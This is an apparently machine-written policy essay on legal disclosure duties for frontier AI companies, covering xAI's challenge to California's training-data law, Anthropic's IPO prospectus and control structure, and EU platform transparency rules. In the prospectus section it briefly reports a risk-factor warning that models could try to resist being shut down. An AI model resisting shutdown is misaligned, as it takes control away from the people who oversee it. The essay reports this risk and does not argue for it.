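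xAI's speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He was inclined to think them factual and uncontroversial, which would have suited the lenient Zauderer test, but he used the intermediate test because the Supreme Court had rarely applied Zauderer beyond misleading advertising. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data. However, he left open whether the summaries would be useful enough in practice and whether the law required more than necessary. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood.

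The vagueness argument did worst. Bernal pointed out that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed on March 17, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). California's attorney general called the summaries "classic commercial speech," as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compared them to ingredient labels and asked the Ninth Circuit to use the Zauderer test, which that court has repeatedly applied where no one was preventing deception. It also noted that xAI's lawyers had themselves compared training data to ingredients when they argued about trade secrets.

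The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed skeptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate. But Popular AI reports that one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, and developers still have to publish.

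A win for xAI would affect other disclosure laws more than a win for California would. A California win would confirm that a state can require something like an ingredient label, which is very different from requiring a company to publish its plans. Sokhansanj warns that if the court adopted xAI's view of compelled speech, it would cast doubt on the newer AI safety laws and on disclosure rules in finance, health and the environment.

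### Business secrets in the European Union

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret in nearly the same way as American law. It expressly leaves in force laws that require companies to reveal information, including trade secrets, to the public or the authorities in the public interest. Companies can still invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects property, free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. Courts then ask whether the disclosure is proportionate to its purpose, so a European legislature has less need than an American one to connect each required fact to a sale.

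In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice allowed the European Medicines Agency to release study reports that two drug companies wanted to keep confidential. The companies had not explained specifically how the release would harm them. Bernal found much the same problem in xAI's complaint.

### Five items from an imagined strategy report

Suppose a US state required each frontier AI company to publish an annual strategy report, starting with information created after the law passed. That would remove most of the argument about broken expectations. Suppose also that the company has public shareholders, which makes it easier to treat facts about the business as commercial speech. The tests would then probably sort five possible entries as follows:

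| Item | Is it a trade secret? | Is there a free speech problem? | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | No | Not if the company copies an existing text; probably if it must defend its views | Publish |
| Voting control | No, apart from some contract terms | Unlikely | Publish promptly |
| Share of computing power kept for internal use | Probably, if exact and current | Unlikely for past figures | Publish late, as a range or an average; file the exact figure confidentially |
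| Target date for automated research | Probably, if specific | Yes, because it is a prediction | File confidentially; publish after the date passes |
| Training recipe | Yes | Less important than the property problem | Withhold; let auditors inspect it |

Companies advertise their missions, so these are not secret. A public benefit corporation already has a purpose in its charter, and a law could require the company to reproduce it. Advocates of publication want to know more, such as whose interests come first when the mission conflicts with profit or with a government's wishes. If the law demanded an answer, the company could cite the X Corp. decision and argue that the state was forcing it to give its opinion on a political question. The vaguest part of a mission statement is therefore the safest for a state to require.

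Voting control is the best candidate for publication, because who holds the votes and who appoints the directors are facts that a rival gains little from knowing. Some terms of investors' contracts could help other investors in a negotiation, but a company could withhold the price at which an investor's notes convert into shares and still reveal how many votes the investor would have afterward. For a company without public shareholders, the state would need another argument that this disclosure is commercial speech, perhaps that business customers want to know who controls a supplier they depend on.

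The method of publication matters most for the share of computing power a company keeps for internal use. Last year's share is a fact about the company's own operations, like its emissions, so the main obstacle to requiring its publication is trade secrecy. AB 2013 already lets developers give ranges for the size of their datasets, and a strategy law could do the same with bands of 20 percentage points. But bands would hide some changes and exaggerate others. An increase from 39% to 41% would move a company into a higher band, while one from 41% to 59% would not.

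When there are only a few companies, publishing their average may not keep each company's figure secret. Suppose a regulator publishes a simple average of 40%, and one company knows that its own share is 30%. If there are two companies, it can calculate that its rival's share is 50%. If there are five, it learns only that the other four average 42.5%.

Delay protects the company better, because an old figure is less useful to a competitor, but it also makes the figure less useful as a warning. The leading models change every few months, so a figure from two years ago would be mainly of historical interest. A reasonable compromise would be for the company to give the regulator the exact figure each quarter and publish a range six months later.

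The **target date for automated research** would be the hardest item to get into a public report. Rivals could use a specific date to decide how fast to move, and the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling weighs heavily against forcing a company to make predictions about its strategy. The law could instead require a company to report only a date that its board has already adopted. That would make the item look more like an existing policy, which is easier to make companies disclose under X Corp., though a court might still consider the date a forecast.

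Letting companies file the target date confidentially would avoid most of the property problem and probably some of the speech problem. The Ninth Circuit has distinguished reports to a government from statements that a company must make directly to the public, although X Corp. shows that courts can also reject reporting requirements. Oregon's drug pricing law, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in 2025, is a useful model. Manufacturers report to a state agency, which decides what is a trade secret and publishes the rest. An AI regulator could release the target date once it had passed. By then it would have lost most of its value to rivals, and people could compare it with what happened.

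The **training recipe** is the clearest trade secret of the five. Publishing it would destroy its value and reveal almost nothing about who holds power or what they intend, so a state would struggle to show even the "possible beneficial effect" that was not enough in Reilly. Auditors may still need to see it, for example to check whether someone has given a model a secret loyalty, but they could examine it on the company's premises without taking a copy. If the government collected the recipe under a promise of confidentiality and later published it, the company would have a strong claim for compensation, because the same kind of promise protected Monsanto's data from 1972 to 1978.

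## What securities law already makes AI companies reveal

Anthropic has already published part of what that imagined strategy report would contain, because it wanted to sell shares to the public. On October 26, 2026, it released a prospectus of about 400 pages, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. US securities law required the company to describe its business, risks, finances and the people who control it, and lets investors sue over false statements. No other duty has made an AI company publish as much about its strategy, although Congress wrote the law for people deciding whether to buy shares.

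### What a US prospectus must contain

The Securities Act of 1933 put Brandeis's remedy of public disclosure into federal law. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC staff check whether the document is complete and clear, and ask for changes if it isn't. They do not judge whether the company is a good investment or whether its plans would benefit anyone.

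A company may submit drafts of its registration statement to the SEC confidentially, as long as it publishes them at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. Anthropic announced that it had submitted its first draft on June 1. The SEC's staff had the document for nearly five months before it became public, which was 24 days before trading began on November 19.

Most of the rules on content cover only material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Five of them bear on strategy:

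- **Business description:** The company describes its products, its competitors and the resources it depends on. The rule does not order it to state a strategy, but if it has announced one before, it must disclose material changes.
- **Risk factors:** The company explains what makes its shares risky. The SEC discourages warnings that could apply to any business.
- **Known trends:** Managers discuss the trends and uncertainties they know about that are reasonably likely to affect results, along with the large payments the company has committed to make.
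- **Use of proceeds:** The company states roughly how much it will spend on each main purpose. If it has no specific plan, it can say so and explain why it is raising the money.
- **Contracts:** The company attaches its important contracts. It can black out terms that are immaterial and that it treats as confidential, and the SEC's staff can ask to see them.

The duty to discuss known trends makes companies reveal the most about their plans, because it covers what managers expect as well as what has happened. The rule on the use of proceeds produces less disclosure than it seems to, because a company that combines new funds with large existing reserves can attribute the new funds to whichever purpose sounds best. Anthropic, for example, expected about $84.6 billion from its share sales after fees, and it already had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

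The main penalty comes from Section 11 of the 1933 Act, which lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out something the rules required. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability if they show they investigated carefully.

Suppose a company sells shares at $75 while hiding a serious problem, and the price is $50 when the truth comes out. A buyer who then sells can claim up to $25 a share under Section 11, minus any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. If the shares had instead climbed to $100 and then dropped only to $80, nobody could claim anything under Section 11, even people who paid $100, because any amount paid above the offer price doesn't count. Those buyers would have to prove fraud under another rule, which requires evidence that the company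 lied deliberately or recklessly.

Liability also leads companies to hedge their claims and write long disclosures. The Supreme Court held in Omnicare (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company therefore takes less legal risk by writing "we believe our safeguards are adequate" than by writing "our safeguards are adequate." Warnings also protect companies, because an investor can hardly complain about a danger that the company described at length.

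### Buyers who must state their plans, and the British strategic report

One American rule requires some investors to publish their intentions. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares and wants to influence control of the company must file a Schedule 13D within five business days. The buyer must disclose any plans for a merger, a sale of major assets, a change to the board, or similar steps, and must update the filing if those plans change materially. Passive investors can file a shorter form. Congress created the duty in 1968, after a wave of takeover bids that gave shareholders little time or information.

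Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter shows how valuable it can be to know who is buying a company's shares. In 2022 his stake passed 5%, but he missed the deadline to disclose it and kept buying. When he did disclose it, he at first used the form for passive investors, and Twitter's shares rose 27% that day. The SEC sued him in 2025, alleging that the delay had let him underpay other shareholders by at least $150 million, a small sum beside the $44 billion he paid for the company.

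Schedule 13D would probably reveal little about Anthropic's most powerful partners, because its disclosure duty does not cover non-voting shares. According to thezvi, Google and Amazon receive Class N shares, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes as having no general voting rights. A supplier's leverage over an AI company also comes mostly from the chips it provides, not the shares it holds.

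The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires the directors of all but small companies to publish a strategic report each year. A quoted company's report must describe its strategy and business model. Directors may leave out impending developments or matters under negotiation if they believe that disclosure would be "seriously prejudicial" to the company's interests.

The exemption answers the objection about copying fairly well. An AI company could keep quiet about a chip deal it was still negotiating or a product due next month, but it would find it harder to justify silence about a settled policy of reserving its best models for itself. However, the directors themselves decide what is prejudicial. If the report is false, they owe compensation only to the company, and only if they knew it was false or were reckless. The report's legal purpose is to help shareholders judge how well the directors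 have promoted the company's success, so a strategy that enriched shareholders at everyone else's expense would reflect well on the directors.

The duty covers only British companies, so it does not apply to Anthropic or OpenAI. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American parent and has no listed shares of its own, so it does not have to describe its strategy either.

### Who controls Anthropic

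Before the prospectus, outsiders had to piece together Anthropic's control arrangements from its corporate charter and its own statements. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an October 7 post on the forum LessWrong, listed who elected each of the seven directors. But the agreement governing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of them, was not public, so loops could only presume that it contained some way for shareholders to dissolve the trust.

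Anthropic's prospectus disclosed much of this. The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, and that share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. The ordinary shares carry the other 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The same article lists the founders' ordinary shares, which total about 1.7 billion. That is roughly 13% of the company, based on the share count implied by the $1.02 trillion valuation in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

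The trust elects four of the seven directors through its own special share. The founders effectively choose the other three. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but the directors it elects form a majority of the board.

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the founders can also get rid of the trust if all seven consent and the shareholders with voting rights approve by majority vote. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that in a dispute about delaying a risky model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights." The removal rule is probably the most useful thing the prospectus revealed about concentrated private power, because it shows who could remove a trust that Anthropic had long presented as a check on the company.

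Anthropic wrote the founders' 50.1% into its plans while the drafts were still confidential. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), in which a deal lawyer compares the seven versions, shows that the first had no founder share. A later draft added one with no expiry date, to be issued immediately before the offering. If the founders can't agree, the share votes in proportion to everyone else's. The public first learned of the plan in September, when reporters obtained details. The drafts, once published, showed when the change was made, but by then Anthropic was within weeks of listing.

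Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, reports that the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Such companies don't need a fully independent nominating committee, and Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

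### Commitments of $895 billion

Anthropic's spending commitments may be a better guide to its strategy than anything it wrote about its mission, because breaking them would be expensive. The company reported $895.4 billion in purchase and lease obligations in an amendment on November 2, and $900.9 billion eight days later. The total is about 26 times its revenue over the previous year, and almost all of it is for computing power and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, and much of the rest extends as far as 2045.

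The filing also identifies the suppliers that Anthropic depends on. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon around $110 billion each over the coming years. It also has an agreement for up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's company SpaceX. That makes a direct competitor one of its largest suppliers, and according to Mint either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Musk could use such a clause to put pressure on a rival, though he would also lose a customer due to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026).

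The totals do not show what the computing power is for. Serving hospitals and banks would need a great deal of it, and so would running thousands of AI agents on the company's own research. A reader who wants to know whether Anthropic will keep its best systems for itself needs the split between these uses more than the total.

### Using AI to build better AI

thezvi read Anthropic's prospectus closely and concluded that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop," meaning that its AI systems would help build their successors. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. He also found that Anthropic would not slow development on its own. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but its other proposals for a slower pace depended on the whole industry.

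Because the company had to connect the plan to its profits, it had to explain what it expected to happen if rivals succeeded first. Advocates of publication want this sort of strategic information, which a mission statement would not have supplied.

UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes an amended filing in which Anthropic warned that AI could speed up its research faster than the company can develop and test safety measures. Anthropic admitted that it had not always recognized past accelerations promptly. It also said it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

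The same filing discussed a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress." UA.News reports that the company might reach the threshold soon and had not identified any current model as exceeding it. In the November 10 amendment, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress. These statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, but a reader who saw only the first could easily have thought that the company had not yet met the threshold.

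It is hard to say how much of this candor was due to securities law. On November 5, five days before the amendment, METR published its finding that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. McCandlish replied the same day, in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. So the company may have been about to disclose its position anyway. Still, because of the listing, it could not leave investors with an out-of-date account, and the prospectus exposed it to lawsuits in a way that a voluntary report on its website would not.

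### Blanks and vague passages

Anthropic's October prospectus left the table of contractual obligations blank, as had the first draft and five confidential amendments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The prospectus also omitted third-quarter revenue. Anthropic added both a week later, but as of November 2 it had still not disclosed its current rate of revenue, the price range, or the number of shares that insiders could sell on each of about 23 possible dates.

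Most of these blanks are ordinary, because companies fill in such figures shortly before they sell shares, but they made the company harder to understand quickly. The $895.4 billion total, probably the most informative number in the document, became public only 17 days before trading began. It excluded $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements without fixed amounts.

The vagueness about safety matters more to the public. In the September draft that Reuters obtained, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff. The draft gave no figure for safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic had separately disclosed that about 6% of its AI research computing power went to safety in one sample week in July. This voluntary statement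 was more specific than the legal document, though it covered only a week that Anthropic had picked.

Risk factors filled about 94 pages of Anthropic's public filing, but the length did not make the disclosure much more useful. Anthropic warned that its models could try to resist being shut down, and *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the filing used the phrase "existential risks to humanity." Few companies have ever told investors anything similar. Yet thezvi thought that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety. That criticism is also reasonable, because the warnings are mild compared with what Amodei has written elsewhere.

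The SEC's review seems to have made the document more accurate about money. The Legal 500 lawyer noticed that Anthropic had deleted a claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" and added caveats to one of its revenue measures. He inferred that the SEC's staff had asked for these changes, since they resemble requests he had seen for a decade. National Law Review cautions that some edits reflect a company's own choices. If the lawyer is right, a government reviewer who can delay a sale can get exaggeration removed from a strategy document. But the deletions he describes concern sales and growth, the subjects the SEC's staff know how to check.

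### What the listing changed

On November 10, Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, which would have valued it at up to about $1.02 trillion. The shares opened about 34% above the final offer price, and the company ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, and a separate sale to business partners raised another $26 billion. Buyers in the separate sale included Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, according to Observer.

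The founders kept control, as the prospectus had said they would. Brandeis had expected buyers to refuse bad terms, but these investors bought shares knowing that all their votes together could never outweigh the founders' one share. They may have paid less because of that, as the Legal 500 lawyer expects investors to do, but nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for with ordinary voting rights. Disclosure was also the condition for raising $107.3 billion, and a company that wants more computing power than its rivals can accept a great deal of publicity for that much money.

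The jump in price also weakens the penalty for false statements in the prospectus. Section 11 compensates investors only for losses below the offer price, so someone who bought at the opening price could lose about a quarter of their money before being entitled to any compensation.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. About 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus covered risks, according to Hindustan Times, compared with about 80 of 261 in Anthropic's September draft. This is weak evidence of which company is more dangerous, since SpaceX also launches rockets and sells internet access, and companies can pad or shorten their risk sections.

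The two companies differ more clearly in who controls them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, based on Reuters reporting, says that SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk, while Anthropic's spreads it among seven people. Both prospectuses stated plainly that ordinary investors would not be in charge, so neither disclosure rules nor the stock market pushed the companies toward the same structure.

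SpaceX's filing also disclosed a contract under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, as capefearadvisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter on Anthropic's finances. Outsiders learned this months before Anthropic's own prospectus appeared. A handful of companies buy from, sell to and invest in one another, so a disclosure duty on one can expose part of another's strategy. Such indirect disclosure is patchy, though. In the same newsletter, capefearadvisors traced a reported $6.8 billion deal between Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave to a press release but found it in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

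OpenAI has not published a prospectus. It filed a confidential draft in June, and in September Altman announced that the company had delayed its plans to list. The SEC's staff may therefore know much about OpenAI's finances and control arrangements that the public does not. Outsiders rely on leaks, reporting and whatever OpenAI chooses to publish. They know, for example, that the company has projected spending about $750 billion on computing power through 2030, but they have no audited table or list of suppliers to compare with Anthropic's.

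OpenAI can stay private for a long time. American companies can raise enormous sums from institutions and wealthy investors without a public prospectus, and Anthropic raised $141.1 billion before it listed. A company has to publish when it seeks money from the public or acquires a large number of shareholders, regardless of how powerful its AI has become.

### Protection for investors

The materiality test is the main reason a company can be frank about money and vague about power in its prospectus. A danger to other people is material only if it could hurt the company financially. Anthropic warned, for instance, that a catastrophic incident might do so much harm that the company could not get insurance for the damages. That warning is useful to shareholders, but people living near the catastrophe would have different questions, and securities law gives them no right to an answer and no claim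 if the answer is false.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which adds slightly to what it must disclose. Delaware law requires these companies to give shareholders a statement at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit and the interests of the people their conduct affects. The company doesn't have to give the statement to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it, though a statement sent to the shareholders of a company this large is unlikely to stay private. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance profit with the public benefit, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

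The public has still benefited from rules written for investors. NPR's legal experts used the prospectus to show how the founders could remove the trust. A legislature could require the same disclosures about votes, trusts and major suppliers from any frontier AI company, listed or not, and have staff review them as the SEC does. If the company were private, the government would lose its easiest defense against a free speech challenge, which is that the facts help investors decide whether to buy shares.

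## What disclosure rules for large online platforms have achieved

The European Union requires companies to publish information based on how many people they reach, whether or not they sell shares. The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes online platforms and search engines explain how they moderate, rank and advertise. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) mostly sets direct limits on the largest digital companies, but it adds some reporting duties. A 2019 regulation, which EU legislators may partly repeal, protects businesses that sell through platforms. None of these laws was written for AI companies, but since 2023 researchers have been checking what platforms publish under the DSA, which makes the DSA the best available test of mandatory disclosure by powerful technology companies.

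### What the Digital Services Act makes platforms reveal

The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates and supervises these "very large" platforms and search engines.

| What the company discloses | Which platforms | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of reasons for each removal or restriction | All but small ones | The affected user, and anyone through a public database |
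| The main parameters of its recommender systems | All but small ones | Anyone, in the terms and conditions |
| An archive of its advertisements | Very large ones | Anyone |
| A yearly risk assessment, with its response to the risks | Very large ones | Regulators first, then the public, with redactions |
| A yearly independent audit | Very large ones | Regulators first, then the public, with redactions |
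| Data for research on risks to society | Very large ones | Approved researchers; a wider group for data that is already public |

A recommender system is the software that chooses what each user sees and in what order. Platforms must explain in plain language which criteria matter most and why, and very large platforms must also offer a version of the system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Platforms don't have to publish the formula, so they can probably comply by listing signals, such as past likes and viewing time, with a sentence or two about each.

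EU law requires large online platforms to keep a public archive showing each ad, who paid for it, when it ran, whom the advertiser targeted and how many people saw it. Amazon objected that its archive would give confidential information to competitors. An EU judge suspended the duty for Amazon in September 2023, but the vice-president of the Court of Justice restored it six months later because a long suspension could have let the harms the law targets continue for years. The General Court rejected Amazon's main case in November 2025.

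Companies may remove material from the published versions of their risk and audit reports if it is confidential, would weaken security or could harm users, but regulators still get the complete text. The European Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act* requires companies to visibly black out the removed text and give regulators a reason for each redaction. To call a passage confidential, a company must show that few people know the information, that disclosure could cause serious harm, and that the interest in secrecy deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest in reading it. The Commission can treat an unjustified redaction as a breach of the law. METR's readers had no such protection, because Anthropic alone decided what to remove from the evidence on its AI research.

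### The database of moderation decisions

When a platform removes a post, hides it or suspends an account, it must give the user its reasons and file them, without personal data, in a public database that the European Commission has run since September 2023. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical study, explains that earlier transparency reports gave only totals covering six months or more, so outsiders learned little about individual decisions.

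*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined the first 100 days of the database. Eight large social media platforms (Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube) filed 353 million statements in that period, or about 3.5 million a day, which was less than a quarter of all statements filed. The same eight filed roughly 6.5 million a day for much of 2024 and 3.4 million a day in late 2025. These figures don't show whether the platforms moderated less in 2025 or counted differently.

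The database has been most useful for catching contradictions, because platforms also describe their moderation in periodic reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation in those reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found that X's entries showed it acting on content almost instantly while stating that people did all the detecting and deciding. On the other platforms, quick decisions go together with heavy automation. X's inconsistent reporting was among the reasons the Commission opened formal proceedings against it in December 2023.

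In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) used the database to check eight platforms against something closer to a stated plan, their risk reports on elections. They examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024, which included the European Parliament elections in June. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had introduced the most measures to protect the elections. LinkedIn and Pinterest had done less, explaining that their users don't come for politics. Yet the platforms' recorded moderation did not change significantly around the vote. Either the platforms did little that was new, or the database's categories were too crude to show it. Tessa and colleagues could not tell which, but their finding at least gives regulators a specific question to ask.

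The Commission responded to earlier complaints about inconsistent reports by imposing common templates from July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports in the new format against 630 million statements. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly signed-in users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people. Even counting every Dutch business and the average number of foreign tourists in a month, the possible total is 28.5 million. Google blamed unclear guidance and the difficulty of recognizing one person on several devices. The error matters because user numbers determine which services face the strictest rules. Still, automated checking on this scale was possible only because the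 reports shared a machine-readable format.

Individual statements are often boilerplate. The law requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark, so each platform chooses its own level of detail (*Towards More Granular Reasoning*, 2026). Most statements cite a breach of the platform's terms and little else. The database's main category field has 17 options, three of which are catch-alls, and the fields that would add detail are optional. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) graded 25 real statements, one per platform, and only five stated that the content was not illegal. The sample is tiny, and a language model coded the statements before the author checked the results. The database must exclude personal data, so the notices users receive may be more informative.

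Texas adopted a similar duty in 2021 with House Bill 20, which requires social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users to publish how they rank and moderate content, report moderation totals twice a year, and explain removals to the affected users. Trade groups for the platforms argued that explaining every removal would be too burdensome, since YouTube alone took down more than a billion comments in three months. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2022. In 2024 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the lower courts to reconsider the case, including whether the required explanations would unduly burden speech.

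Platforms in the EU have filed billions of statements and stayed in business, so the duty to file them is feasible, but the statements explain little. Texas would find it hard to copy the EU's risk assessment requirement if its courts followed X Corp. v. Bonta, which protected a platform's reasons for its policies as opinion.

An AI company starts only a few large training runs a year and probably doesn't often change who can use its strongest model, so these decisions are few enough for it to explain each one properly.

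### Risk reports and audits

The risk reports took much longer to reach the public. X gave the Commission its first report on September 14, 2023, and a journalist requested a copy twelve days later. The Commission refused without assessing the contents, because it presumed that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests. It later added that disclosure would undermine its own investigation, and then that public reactions might interfere with the auditors' work.

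The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, found the Commission's refusal to be maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, the law obliges platforms to publish these reports whether or not the Commission is investigating them, so it is unreasonable to presume that everything in the reports is sensitive. X published a redacted version on November 27, 2024, the last day the law allowed and more than 14 months after it had filed the report. The journalist complained that X had blacked out key parts.

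The confidential version of X's risk report contributed to official action a little over three months after X filed it. In December 2023 the Commission opened its investigation of X, partly because it thought X had not properly assessed certain dangers in the report. It is harder to find an effect of the public version, which appeared after the Commission had announced its preliminary findings against X.

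Civil society groups had anticipated the problem with the narrative reports. In *Joint Statement Transparency DSA* (2024), which the Center for Democracy & Technology published shortly before the first reports came out, they asked platforms to reveal their methods and enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the assessments were complete and accurate. Without that information, a report that lists a danger and a remedy gives readers little to test. Tessa and colleagues could test the election measures only because they had separate records.

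Audits have more legal force than a voluntary review such as METR's. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive," "positive with comments" or "negative." If the opinion is anything less than "positive," the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain what it will do instead. Under European Union audit rules, the auditor should be highly, though not absolutely, confident of having missed no errors or omissions.

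But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) found several parts of the framework ambiguous. Auditors can check fairly easily whether a company assessed a risk, but it is much harder to check whether it did so well. X's auditors also did not finish until August 2024, a month after the Commission announced its preliminary findings.

### The fine against X

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. According to *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* on the legal blog EU Law Radar, €45 million was for the blue checkmarks, which anyone could buy and which misled users about whose identity X had verified. Another €40 million was for obstructing researchers and €35 million was for the advertisement archive, so €75 million concerned the duties to disclose.

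The European Commission found that X's ad archive left out the content and topic of ads and who paid for them, and took too long to return results. X also barred researchers from collecting public posts automatically. Pingen reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's official access procedure hindered researchers further.

In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had also made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. It had made similar complaints about TikTok's advertisement archive, and on the day it fined X, it accepted legally binding promises from TikTok to show ads in full, update the archive within 24 hours, and reveal advertisers' targeting criteria. Pressure from a regulator therefore improved at least one company's commitments. Approved researchers could not request unpublished data from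 platforms until late October 2025, so it is too early to judge how well this works.

The dispute with X became political in 2026. X had 90 working days to deal with the problems in its archive and its treatment of researchers, but it asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, calling the investigation incomplete and superficial. Respekt's *Síť X se odvolala proti unijní pokutě ve výši 120 milionů eur* (2026), a Czech news article on the appeal, reports that the US State Department imposed sanctions on five people a few weeks after the fine, including Thierry Breton, the EU's former chief digital regulator.

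In September, the US Justice Department applied to support X in court. This was the department's second intervention for one of Musk's companies in three months (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X can legitimately use its appeal to argue that the Commission got the facts or the procedure wrong. But few companies can get their own government to sanction a former regulator or join a lawsuit over a disclosure rule, and the companies that most need a check are the most likely to be able to do so.

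The fine was also small compared with the legal maximum of 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. By the end of August 2026, fines under the DSA totaled €870 million, including €550 million against the shopping site AliExpress, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

### Reports under the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets special rules for gatekeepers, companies the European Commission designates because so many businesses and consumers depend on them. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Most of the rules directly limit what gatekeepers may do. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar ones from competitors.

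Three reporting duties support the limits:

- **Compliance reports:** Each gatekeeper tells the Commission at least once a year how it is following the rules, and publishes a summary without confidential material.
- **Profiling:** It gives the Commission an independently audited description of how it profiles consumers, and publishes an overview.
- **Acquisitions:** It tells the Commission about any planned takeover of another digital company, however small, including the price and the rationale. The Commission publishes a yearly list.

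The takeover notices come closest to what advocates of publication want from AI companies, because the gatekeeper has to give its reason for a decision that could increase its power. But only the Commission and national authorities see that reason, and they may be unable to act on it. Many small takeovers fall below the size thresholds for merger review, and in 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that national authorities can't refer a merger to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. The notices also cover only deals that transfer control, so Google can commit tens of billions of dollars to Anthropic without filing one if it doesn't gain control.

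The compliance reports at least gave the Commission material to investigate. The first gatekeepers published their summaries in March 2024, and the Commission opened cases against Alphabet, Apple and Meta within three weeks. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaking the conduct rules. It is unclear how much the reports contributed to these cases, because competitors had been complaining for months and had strong reasons to scrutinize the gatekeepers.

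The part of the DMA most likely to reduce a company's power is its data-sharing requirement, which has little to do with publication. In July 2026 the Commission issued a binding decision that makes Google share search data with rivals, and Search Engine Journal reports that chatbots with search functions can qualify for access. Rivals can use the data to improve their own products, which they could not do with a public summary of Google's compliance.

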